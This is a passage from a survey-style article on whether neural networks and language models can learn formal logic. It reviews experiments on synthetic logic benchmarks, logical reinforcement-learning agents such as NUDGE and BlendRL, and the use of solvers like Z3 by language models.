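Then they trained BERT in the normal way, on problems from two generators. One generator draws facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. The other first decides at random which adjectives will be true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Either one can produce any SimpleLogic problem, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which generator produced it. The table gives BERT's accuracy for proofs of two, four and six steps, where random guessing would score 50%.

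| Trained on | Tested on | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training on a mixture of both didn't fix the problem. The new model did well on the mixture, but its accuracy on six-step problems dropped to 55.2% when the researchers slightly changed the answers-first generator.

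BERT had picked up clues that correlate with the answer, such as the number of rules. An extra rule can never stop a conclusion from following, so the answer is more often "true" for problems with more rules. In the rules-first data, it was "true" for 50% of the problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this correlation from the training data, accuracy on six-step problems from the other generator rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But there are many such clues, and combinations of them also correlate with the answer. For one combination of three clues, 99% of the answers were "true", and balancing just that combination would have taken at least 56 times as much data.

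The model tested was old and could not write out its reasoning, so we can't infer much from this result about how well a current reasoning model would do on SimpleLogic. The result does show that a near-perfect score on new problems from the same generator is poor evidence that a network has learned a general method.

### Problems that mislead people

A later study included much larger models, and its main result seems to count against learning. The study starts from a theory of human reasoning errors. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? About 60% of people say yes. That doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if only the second alternative is true. According to the theory, people treat the first statement as a list of alternatives, and when they learn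 that Sally has a king, they keep the alternative that mentions a king and drop the other too early.

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used a program based on this theory to generate 383 problems that should each lead a person into a fallacy. They wrote the problems as stories, for example about an alchemist testing substances, and asked 38 language models what, if anything, follows. A solver then checked whether each answer followed from the premises.

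The models were right 40.6% of the time on average, with scores from 18.6% to 91.7%. The researchers measured general capability by each model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. This rating had almost no correlation with logical correctness (0.004). A larger share of the better-rated models' wrong answers matched the predicted human fallacy. Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference, turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into correct answers.

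The result is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. The researchers kept only problems that people were expected to get wrong, and a model that learned from human writing is likely to share some human habits. Chatbot Arena votes reflect many qualities besides careful deduction. The reasoning models in the sample were limited to 2,400 thinking tokens, and all 38 models date from early 2025 or before. An answer that merely repeats a premise also counts as valid, so the scoring doesn't separate cautious models from clever ones. The study does establish that some of these models made elementary logical mistakes despite high general ratings.

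### What a deeper proof costs to learn

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much training it takes to teach a model logic. They used ScaleLogic, a generator of logic problems that lets the experimenter set the proof length and the richness of the logic separately.

In each problem the model sees a list of facts and rules and four candidate conclusions, exactly one of which follows. The generator builds a proof for each candidate by working backwards. It starts from a conclusion such as "Alice is a mammal", adds a rule that would yield it, and finds support for each premise of that rule in the same way, until the proof reaches the chosen depth. Then it breaks three of the four proofs by deleting a fact or rule. Where the logic has "not", it sometimes changes an "is" to "is not" instead. All four candidates look equally well supported until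 someone follows the proofs through. Random five-letter strings replace the real words, so knowing about mammals doesn't help. The researchers checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with Z3 and found no wrong labels.

The depth D is the number of proof steps that must be done in sequence. Richness has five levels, each adding one logical word to the previous one.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, in its version without long chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, the model got a reward of 1 for choosing the right conclusion and 0 otherwise, and it never saw a worked proof. For each depth, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on problems of every depth up to D, and counted the training steps T until it got 90% of new problems right. At every level of richness, the counts fitted a power law closely:

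T = a × D^γ

Here a is a constant and γ is the exponent. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of training steps by 2^γ, so the number doubles when γ = 1, quadruples when γ = 2, and goes up eightfold when γ = 3. Training steps on deeper problems also involve longer texts, so the researchers fitted a second set of exponents, ranging from 1.44 to 3.12, to the total amount of computation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the two sets of exponents.

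| Logic | Example of a rule | γ for training steps | Doubling the depth: training steps | Doubling the depth: computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If … then" only | If Alice is a cat, she is a mammal | 1.05 | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |
| Adding "and" | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, she is a mammal | 1.67 | × 3.2 | × 4.8 |
| Adding "not" | If Alice is a mammal, she is not a bird | 1.77 | × 3.4 | × 4.8 |
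| Adding "or" | If Alice is a pet, she is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | × 4.3 | × 6.1 |
| Adding "for all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | × 6.1 | × 8.7 |

The individual runs show the same thing. With "if … then" alone, depth 16 took 12 training steps and depth 64 took 53, so four times the depth took about four times as many steps. In the richest logic, depth 8 took 98 steps. The power law predicts 98 × (14/8)^2.60, or about 420 steps, for depth 14, and the run took 414. If the law continued to hold, depth 56 would take about 15,000 steps, but nobody has tested it that far.

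With "if … then" alone, a proof is a single chain, and learning to follow each extra link takes about as much training as the last. "And" makes the model establish several premises before it can use a rule, and "or" makes it rule out alternatives or show that they all lead to the same conclusion. The longer, wordier prompts of richer problems don't explain the difference, because the exponent hardly changed when the researchers padded the simple rules with empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False".

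Training on shallow problems first and moving to deeper ones as the model improved lowered the exponent for the richest logic from 2.60 to 2.30, so doubling the depth required about five times as many steps instead of six. Using a model twice as large, Qwen3-8B, helped less, lowering the exponent only to 2.53.

The training needed to learn proofs grows as a power law of their depth, which matters a great deal for the dispute over logic. If the growth had been exponential, each additional proof step would have multiplied the training needed by a fixed factor, and deep proofs would soon have become infeasible to learn. An exponential curve fitted the results worse at all five levels. The power law describes these experiments well, but extrapolating it to depth 100 is risky because the richest logic was tested only up to depth 14 and most of the curves rest on one training run per depth.

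The richest level is also much more limited than full first-order logic. Its rules use "for all" but not "there exists", each problem mentions at most two people, and no proof uses contradiction. With only two people, two rules without variables could replace each "for all" rule, and none of the problems could keep a solver running forever.

Christiano doubted that practice on easy, checkable sentences would teach a learner to reason soundly about hard ones, and tests on problems deeper than those in training partly support his doubt. Models trained up to depth 14 solved some deeper problems, but they got only 40% right at depth 28, where guessing would give 25%. At about three times the training depth, they did no better than guessing. The method they learned became less accurate as depth increased, whereas the rules of logic work at any depth.

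Wang and colleagues also tested six larger models, without special training, on the richest problems, with 30 problems at each depth. All six got worse as depth increased. GPT-4o was close to guessing at depth 8, while Qwen3.5-397B was still above chance at depth 32. The strongest models of late 2026, which include none of these six, may well get further. But an ordinary program can solve any ScaleLogic problem without training, in time proportional to the size of the proof. A solver is therefore hard to beat at pure deduction from a tidy list of facts, and the main reason to teach a network logic is that it might get better at other things.

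### Gains outside logic

Wang and colleagues found that logic training improved their models' scores on eight sets of mathematics and science questions that have nothing to do with invented adjectives. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 49.4% to 60.1% after training on the richest logic up to depth 14. Its score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, doubled from 21.7% to 43.8%. Models trained on "if … then" alone never averaged above 52%, even with problems 96 steps deep. Qwen3-8B gained nearly as much as the smaller model, rising from 50.9% to 60.5%.

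One of the mathematics questions asks how many whole numbers k from −500 to 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. The equation reduces to a quadratic. The original model looked for values of k that give the quadratic a single root, found two, and answered 2. It failed in all eight attempts. The model with logic training also considered the case where the quadratic has two roots but the logarithms allow only one of them. This happens for all 500 negative values of k, and adding k = 8 gives the correct answer, 501. The model answered correctly in seven of eight attempts. The "or" problems also require going through cases and ruling some of them out.

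The researchers ran several comparisons to find out where the gain came from, all with problems of depth 8 in the richest logic:

| Training | New ScaleLogic problems | Average on the eight outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for correct format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

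In the last row, a model trained to copy flawless proofs did better on the logic problems than the one trained by reward, but lost half its score on everything else. Wang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because the model specialised in short formal proofs and lost more general skills. To improve on other tasks, a model apparently has to find its own way to the answer and be rewarded for getting it right, rather than just being shown correct logic.

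It's less clear how much of the gain comes from logic. During the successful training, the average length of the model's answers grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens. The model learned to write long chains of thought, which it had not been doing before, and that alone could help with mathematics. Training on any hard problems with checkable answers might have the same effect. The researchers tried one alternative, satisfiability problems in propositional logic, which raised the average score to 54.2% at best. That is most of the way to the 55.7% in the table, but well short of the 60.1% from deeper ScaleLogic problems. They didn't compare against a model that had spent the same computation practising mathematics, which would be the most informative test of whether logic is special.

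Other work on synthetic logic supports the same conclusion but adds less. *SLR* (2025) describes a curriculum of tasks in which a model must discover a logical rule from examples. Training on it improved results on those tasks and on other reasoning tests, and ordering the tasks from easy to hard worked better than a random or reversed order.

In *FOL-Traces*, Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025) generated 7.4 million examples (3.5 billion tokens) of logical formulas being simplified step by step, and used a program to check each step. They then trained a small network of 125 million weights only on these examples. It correctly judged whether unfamiliar formulas were true or false 76% of the time for the simplest formulas and 92% for the most complicated. A network that worked formulas out piece by piece would probably do worse on the complicated ones, so this one may have relied on clues like those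 BERT learned. Lee and colleagues didn't test for gains outside logic, and they caution that training on such artificial examples may not transfer well to ordinary reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also checked the steps behind their trained model's correct answers. Of about 89,000 statements, 94.6% followed from the given facts. In about a tenth of the correct answers, however, the earlier statements didn't clearly establish the conclusion. Some of these arguments may be sound but omit a step, in which case the automatic check wouldn't recognize them as sound. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a much larger reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, which often reached the correct conclusion without first establishing the intermediate results it depended on.

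## Building logic into an agent's representation and policy

The models trained on ScaleLogic had to learn by trial and error how to apply a rule, and their accuracy fell on proofs deeper than those in training. A designer can instead give the agent an exact procedure for applying rules and let it learn which rules to use. The agent then receives facts about objects and relations instead of pixels or raw text, and its policy is a list of weighted rules.

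Researchers began to build such agents in the late 1990s under the name relational reinforcement learning. They combined reinforcement learning with programs that learn logical rules from examples. They tested the agents on the blocks world, where an agent has to stack blocks on a table without knowing at first what its actions do. An agent that keeps separate estimates for "put block a on block b" and "put block c on block d" has to learn each one from scratch. If it uses variables in place of particular blocks, it can learn about putting any block on any other, and use what it learned from a few blocks when there are more.

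Logic could help such an agent learn faster, cope with changed situations, or reach a higher final score on the task it trained on. These gains don't always occur together.

### From the screen to an action

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues built an agent named NUDGE (*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, 2023). One of the games it plays is GetOut, where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy.

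At each moment, NUDGE starts from a list of the objects on the screen with their types and positions. Small functions turn the list into facts, each with a value between 0 and 1. The function for "close by", for example, takes the positions of two objects and returns a higher value the closer the objects are. The facts at one moment might be "the key is to the player's right" (0.9), "the player doesn't have the key" (1.0), and "the enemy is close by" (0.3, because the enemy is some distance away).

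NUDGE then compares the facts with its rules. Two of them are, in words:

- If the player doesn't have the key and the key is to the player's right, go right.
- If an enemy is close to the player, jump.

In a simplified version of the calculation, each action's score is the weight of its rule times the values of the rule's conditions. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.9, going right scores 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.72 and jumping scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If these were the only two actions, the agent would go right with probability 0.61 and jump with probability 0.39.

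Learning adjusts the weights. A second component, the critic, is a neural network that estimates how much reward is still to come. After each action, NUDGE calculates

δ = reward + γ × (critic's estimate now) − (critic's estimate before),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the agent goes right and gets no reward yet, but the critic's estimate rises from 2.0 to 3.0. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0.97. A positive δ means that things went better than expected, so the update makes the same action more likely in the same situation. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of the key rule rises from 0.80 to about 0.83 and the weight of the jump rule falls from 0.90 to about 0.89. The jump rule changes less because its condition was mostly false, so it had little influence on the choice.

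The weights matter a lot. In Loot, a game about opening chests with matching keys, NUDGE scored 5.66. With the same rules but every weight fixed at 1, it scored 0.51, about the same as random play (0.57).

NUDGE produces a logical policy, but it relies partly on ordinary deep learning to find the rules. Its search starts with very simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules that pick the same actions as a neural network that has already learned the game. In the game Loot, eight rules found this way worked better than 40 generated without the network's guidance.

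### Learning speed

Kimura, Ono and colleagues' text-game agent shows a large gain in speed. The agent must find a coin in a set of connected rooms. A converter turns each room's description into 26 true-or-false values, such as whether there is an exit to the north and whether the agent has already gone that way. Kimura and colleagues trained several agents on 50 small games and tested them on 50 new games, many of them larger. The table gives the average reward on the hardest version, out of a maximum of 1.

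| Agent | After 100 epochs | After 200 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network reading the text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Network given the 26 values | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Network given the values and "and" combinations of them | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| First-order rules over the same values | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The network with the 26 values almost caught up in the end, so the rules mainly saved training time. The facts account for most of the difference in final score.

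The learned rules are short and amount to a standard method for searching a maze. The agent goes in direction x if there is an exit that way that it hasn't tried and didn't arrive through. If it has tried every exit, it goes back the way it came. Because x can stand for any direction, experience with a northern exit also changes what the agent does at a southern one, while an ordinary network has separate inputs for the two. This sharing probably explains much of the speed, since ready-made "and" combinations hardly helped without it.

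First-order logic can also describe the task. In *FORM*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2025) studied an agent on a grid that must visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then the goal. The reward for reaching the goal depends on where the agent has been, which it can't see from the grid. A reward machine solves this by tracking the agent's progress. It is a small diagram of stages, such as "still collecting yellow" and "now find a blue one", connected by arrows labelled with the event that moves the agent to the next stage. The agent gets the reward when it follows the final arrow.

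In propositional logic, each checkpoint needs its own symbol, and the machine needs a separate stage for every set of yellow checkpoints the agent may have visited. Two yellow checkpoints require four stages, and six require 64. A first-order machine needs only one arrow, labelled "for all X, if X is yellow, the agent has visited X". Likewise, one arrow labelled "there exists a blue X" replaces a separate arrow for each blue checkpoint. The agent still has to remember which checkpoints it has visited, so Ardon and colleagues include a yes-or-no value for each one in its observation.

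Their system works out the machine from records of the agent's attempts and trains a separate policy for each stage. They compared it with a similar system limited to propositional logic on three tasks:

- When the agent had to visit all the yellow checkpoints and then the goal, both systems found the correct machine, but the first-order one learned to do the task much faster because it had fewer policies to train.
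- When it had to visit any green checkpoint except one and avoid lava, the two performed about equally. Both machines had the same number of stages.
- When it had to visit any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and then the goal, the propositional system ran out of time without finding the machine. The first-order system learned the task as well as an agent that had received the correct machine from the start.

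The quantifiers therefore helped when they made the machine smaller. An ordinary network with memory also reached a high score quickly on the yellow task, though it never found the best policy.

### Carrying rules over to new situations

The rule "if an enemy is close, jump" applies to five enemies as easily as to one, because "an enemy" is a variable that can stand for any of them. A network whose inputs are the positions of one player, one key and one enemy has no inputs for the other four enemies. Even if its designers add them, the network hasn't learned what they mean. Rules with variables avoid this problem as long as the new situation depends on the same relations as the old one.

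Delfosse and colleagues tested this by changing their games after training, without any retraining:

| Change | Random play | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loot: chests in different colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| GetOut: a larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| 3Fishes: eat green fish and avoid red ones, instead of going by size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |

The neural agent did little better than random play in all three. NUDGE's third result is partly due to the researchers, who replaced "is bigger" with "same colour" in its rules by hand. This shows that people can easily edit the rules, but the agent didn't adapt by itself. On a harder version of Loot, where both agents were tested on the game they had trained on, NUDGE scored 9.2 and the neural agent a close 8.4, with a wide spread between runs. In these games, logic improved transfer much more than it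 improved the final score.

The neural agent received the same objects as NUDGE, but as positions and speeds, without ready-made relations like "to the right of", which may have put it at a disadvantage. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, with agents whose policies are short programs. These programs aren't first-order rules, but researchers also claim that they generalize to new situations better than networks do.

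One of the tests trains agents to control a robot on small grids, then tests them on a 100 × 100 grid. Earlier work had given the network the whole grid, whereas the programs could check only a few conditions, such as whether the way ahead was clear. On the large grid, that network failed completely in four of the five tasks and scored 0.01 in the other. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network only the results of the programs' checks, along with its own previous action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on four tasks on the large grid, while the program-learning method did so on two.

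In the other test, a car-racing game, neural drivers had crashed on every new track, while the programs had finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs finished because they drove more slowly, so they trained new neural drivers with half the reward for speed. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the first training track, but about three-quarters of those also finished one new track, and about two-thirds finished another. On a second training track, only four of 15 learned to finish, but all four also finished both new tracks they were tested on.

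So some of the advantage credited to symbolic policies came from what the agent could see and what it was rewarded for. Rajabpour and colleagues don't rule out an advantage for programs. They recommend tests that require something hard for networks to learn, such as a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out.

Neural agents do transfer poorly, though. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Atari video games in ways that mostly made them easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stand still. In Pong, the opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height. The researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which should help the player. The agents' scores dropped because they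 had learned to watch the opponent.

About 130 people practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried a changed version. In 13 of the games, they did better on the changed version than on the original. IMPALA, the most robust of the neural agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, although its average over a wider set of changes stayed above that of human experts.

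Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that work from a list of objects. As expected, changing the colours hardly affected them. Agents that choose actions with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects, lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops, and symbolic agents also learned to follow the opponent in Pong. A rule such as "if the opponent's paddle is above mine, move up" is good logic, but it works only while the opponent follows the ball. Like BERT with its count of the rules, an agent that learns rules from reward can rely on a clue that merely correlates with the right answer, although people can read such a rule and delete it.

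### Final score, and a rule that did harm

In *SymDQN*, Amador and Gierasimczuk (2025) added logical parts to a neural agent and measured the effect of different combinations. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and collects shapes. A cross is worth 1 point, a circle −1, and a square 0.

Amador and Gierasimczuk trained one module to sort the grid's cells by kind of shape and another to predict the reward for each kind. The first module's training included three first-order sentences: every shape has a label, no shape has two labels, and different shapes have different labels. They then tried two ways of using the modules' predictions. A filter, applied only after training, rules out moves whose immediate reward is well below the best available. A reasoning rule, applied during training, requires the agent to give move A a higher long-term value than move B whenever A brings a higher immediate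 reward.

The table shows the share of available points each agent collected, averaged over five runs, and the share of circles it hit at the end.

| Agent | Score at epoch 50 | Score at epoch 250 | Circles hit at epoch 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural agent alone | 0.24 | 0.64 | 10% |
| With the two modules | 0.43 | 0.66 | 8% |
| With modules and filter | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0% |
| With modules and reasoning rule | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0% |
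| With everything | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0% |

The best version was far ahead early on, but by the end its lead had shrunk to 0.07. The reasoning rule made the final score worse than the plain network's. The rule is false as a guide to good play. If three crosses lie behind a circle, stepping on the circle loses 1 point and then gains 3, but the rule steers the agent towards an empty cell. Formal logic guarantees that conclusions follow from the premises, but it doesn't correct a false premise like this one.

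The environment is small and simple, and Amador and Gierasimczuk say the method needs testing in harder ones. They also gave the agent a good deal of help by cutting the image into 25 cells, specifying five kinds of content for the recognition module, and writing the function that calculates where each move leads.

### Who supplies the predicates?

The main objection to this approach is that it depends on this kind of help. If an engineer has to work out the important relations in every new game, the agent's success is due more to the engineer than to logic. Someone who gives an agent the predicate "already visited" has solved much of the maze in advance. In the coin game, the 26 values raised an ordinary network's final score from 0.04 to 0.97, and the first-order rules then added only 0.03. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that NUDGE can match a neural policy only if its predicates are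 expressive enough, and they leave the automatic discovery of predicates to later work.

An agent can learn some predicates. SymDQN's module learned to tell crosses from circles without a label for each picture, although its designers had fixed the number of kinds of object. A language model can also write predicates. In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a description of a game and its objects, along with example rules from NUDGE. GPT-4o wrote the predicates, the Python code that computes their values, and the rules for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning then set the weights.

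BlendRL also trains a neural policy that works from pixels, and mixes the two:

probability of an action = β × (neural policy's probability) + (1 − β) × (logical policy's probability).

The value of β depends on the situation. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey, the language model wrote rules that favour the neural policy when a monkey or a falling coconut is close, and the logical policy when nothing is around. The logical policy finds the ladders, and the neural policy handles the dodging and punching. Mixing the policies can also make up for gaps in the rules. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, an overview by the same group, describes a game where the language model's rules left out that the player could shoot enemies, and the neural policy took over when enemies threatened.

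These are the scores in three Atari games, where 100 is human level:

| Game | PPO (neural) | DQN (neural) | NUDGE (logical) | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 98.4 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | 61.3 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

Here the gain is in final score, and it is large. The logical agent alone did worse than random play in Seaquest, which needs quick reactions, so the mixture clearly matters. The rules may not account for all of the gain, because BlendRL's critic also used the list of objects. The method was also tested on only three games, and it still needs a program that finds the objects on the screen.

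BlendRL answers the practical side of the objection, since no expert had to write rules for each game. But the knowledge in those rules came from a network trained on human text. Those who favour learning can fairly say that this knowledge came from learning, and that logic put it in a form that a small agent could use quickly and people could check.

### Writing relations into training text

The same idea could apply to language models, which have to work out who did what to whom from word order. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested models on problems in algebra, biology and chemistry, and found that they struggled more when they had to consider more things together to satisfy a single condition. The total number of things mentioned in a problem was a poor guide to its difficulty.

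Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, proposes adding the relations to the text before training. Suppose that in a story Bob insults Joe, and Sue, who likes Joe, takes revenge on Bob. A program that analyses sentences would attach extra tokens to the names:

- Bob: insulter, target of revenge
- Joe: insulted, liked
- Sue: liker, avenger

The model would learn to predict both the names and the extra tokens. It might then learn the rule that if x insults y and z likes y, z takes revenge on x. In the recoded text, the rule's condition becomes a check for four tokens: "insulter" at one name, "insulted" and "liked" together at another, and "liker" at a third. Valiant shows that many rules turn into checks like this, joined by "or". If the number of tokens in each check is fixed, a learner can find such a formula in time that grows only as a power of the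 text's length. That power can still be high, but Valiant expects real text to be easier than the worst case because related words tend to be close together.

The recoding loses some information. If the story adds that Joan likes Bill, both Sue and Joan carry the token "liker", and nothing records who likes whom. The four-token check would then wrongly predict that Joan takes revenge on Bob. Valiant replies that a trained network won't learn exactly this check, and that testing on real text would show whether it makes the same error. He hasn't run that test with this encoding, but he cites a small study from 2008 in which he and a colleague used a different encoding and got better predictions of missing words.

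The extra computation required is also uncertain. Valiant hopes that the data will grow by a factor of about ten or less, and that using simpler networks will offset the increase. The program that adds the tokens would have to recognise that "Joe" and a later "he" refer to the same person, and whenever it got this wrong, the model would train on a false relation.

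## Handing problems to a logic solver

An agent can also keep its training as it is and call a solver when a problem needs one, with a language model as the translator. Here is a short problem to try this on:

*The glass, the paint and the tools arrive at 9, 10 and 11 o'clock, one delivery each hour. The paint doesn't arrive until the glass has. The tools don't arrive last. What arrives last?*

The model writes G, P and T for the three arrival times and turns the sentences into a program for Z3:

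- G, P and T are each 9, 10 or 11
- AllDifferent(G, P, T)
- G < P
- T ≠ 11

The program crashes because Z3 has no function called AllDifferent. The error message goes back to the model, which changes the name to Distinct, and the program runs. Z3 returns a solution with the glass at 9, the tools at 10 and the paint at 11. The glass and the tools could swap places, so the program must check that the paint is last in every solution. It adds the constraint P ≠ 11, and Z3 returns "unsat", which means the paint must arrive last.

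Crashes like this are common. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write programs in several languages. Most of the programs that produced no output were Z3 programs in which one model, Qwen3.8-27B, called functions that don't exist.

Suppose instead that the model misreads the second sentence and writes P < G. Z3 then puts the glass last, and adding G ≠ 11 gives "unsat" again. The agent now has a proof of the wrong answer and no error message to prompt it to fix the translation. Leaving out Distinct would do less harm, because the paint could then arrive at 10 or 11. The program would find no definite answer, which would give the agent a reason to recheck its translation.

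Strong models make these silent mistakes too. For *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) manually examined 80 faulty programs written by GPT-5 and Qwen3. Most of them misstated a constraint. One program had a meeting time of 9:16 instead of 9:18, and another treated a start time as an end time.

### When a solver raises the score

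Suppose a model translates a share t of the problems correctly, and the agent gets the remaining problems right at a rate f. Its accuracy with the solver is

accuracy = t + (1 − t) × f

The solver helps only if this accuracy is higher than the model's score without it. Say the unaided score is 0.92 and t is 0.85. If f is 0.5, the accuracy is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925, a small gain. If f is 0.33, the accuracy is about 0.90, a loss. The break-even value of f is 0.47.

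An agent can still get the right answer after a bad translation. If the program keeps crashing, the agent can fall back on its own reasoning, and if the program runs, the wrong statements may lead to the right answer by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that falling back works 70% of the time and luck 20%. Out of 100 problems, the model mistranslates 15. If nine of those programs crash and six run, the agent gets 6.3 + 1.2 = 7.5 of the 15 right, so f is 0.5. If only four crash and 11 run, it gets 2.8 + 2.2 = 5 right, so f is 0.33. With the same number of bad translations, the solver helps in the first case and hurts in the second, because the agent recovers less often when a bad translation runs than when it crashes.

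The formula assumes that a correct translation always leads to a correct answer, which requires the solver to finish in time and the problem to state everything the answer depends on. Both scores in the comparison must also come from the same problems. Setting f equal to the unaided score would be a mistake, because a model may well also reason poorly about the sentences it mistranslates.

The room for improvement depends on the model's score without the solver. Even perfect translations into logic can add at most eight points to a score of 92%, while mediocre ones can add a great deal to a score of 28%.

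### Solvers with the models of 2023 and 2024

The best-known systems of this kind, LINC and Logic-LM, date from 2023. LINC uses a language model to translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, then uses a theorem prover to check whether the conclusion follows. It makes several translations and takes a majority vote on the results, which helps against random errors but not against a misreading that the model makes every time. Logic-LM supports several formal languages, each with its own solver, and sends error messages back to the model so that it can correct its translation.

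*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), a paper on training models with feedback from a solver, describes Logic-LM's gains on several benchmarks, including one based on analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Amonkar and colleagues (2025) caution that the great successes reported for translating problems for a solver came before reasoning models.

In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) show how much solvers could still help GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They gave it four solvers and let it choose one for each problem. It chose correctly 98% of the time. They also tested GPT-4o without a solver but with the type of reasoning named in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

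| Task | GPT-4o alone | With the type of reasoning named | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial rules) | 82.2 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | 45.5 | 60.3 | 94.7 |
| Putting seven objects in order | 67.3 | 74.4 | 95.6 |
| Matching patients to clinical trials | 71.3 | 78.0 | 82.3 |
| FOLIO (more natural English) | 63.7 | 76.0 | 69.1 |

ProofWriter's sentences, such as "If someone is quiet then they are round", translate into logic almost word for word, and using a solver doubled GPT-4o's score there. On FOLIO, naming the type of reasoning helped more than the solver. Most of GPT-4o's remaining errors with solvers were answers with the wrong meaning, and few were formulas that a solver couldn't parse.

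Weak models had the opposite problem. Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.7% alone on a mixture of the five tasks but 8.0% with solvers, because it wasn't proficient enough in the solvers' languages to write valid statements. Training it on about 5,000 translations raised this to 41.0%, still below its score alone. Of three small models given this training, only Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, which specialises in programming, did better with solvers (59.6%) than alone (56.0%). A model therefore has to be fairly capable before a solver helps it.

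### Arithmetic, entailment and zebra puzzles

In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (December 2025), He and Wang tried to work out which problems benefit from a solver. They tested GPT-4o and CodeLlama-13B, a much smaller model that specialises in Python, on five sets of problems.

Three of the sets contain school arithmetic problems. GSM8K has ordinary word problems. GSM-Reversed gives the answer and hides one of the numbers in the question. GSM-Hard replaces a number with a much larger one, so in one problem someone buys eight packs of 7,053,422 canvas bags. EntailmentBank problems require finding the steps that lead from known facts to a conclusion. ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles about a row of houses whose occupants differ in features such as name, lunch and favourite colour. The clues are statements like "Peter is directly left of the person who eats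 spaghetti", and the task is to work out who lives in each house.

GPT-4o either reasoned in a chain of thought or wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, or in Python with a library for solving equations or constraints. In some runs, the prompt included one example of a good translation, with each sentence of the problem copied above the code for it. If a program had a syntax error, the model could try again up to ten times. These are GPT-4o's scores, in percent:

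| Task | Chain of thought | Prolog | Prolog with example | Python | Python with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 71.3 | 78.0 | 75.7 | 72.6 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ZebraLogic, easy | 77.9 | 64.6 | 96.8 | 69.7 | 96.4 |
| ZebraLogic, hard | 8.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| ZebraLogic, all | 28.2 | 28.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 | 71.7 |

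GPT-4o scored 94.6% on GSM8K by itself and did worse with every kind of program. These problems take only a few steps, so there is little for a solver to do, and translating them can still introduce errors. Programs did help on GSM-Hard, but a calculator would probably have given much of the same benefit.

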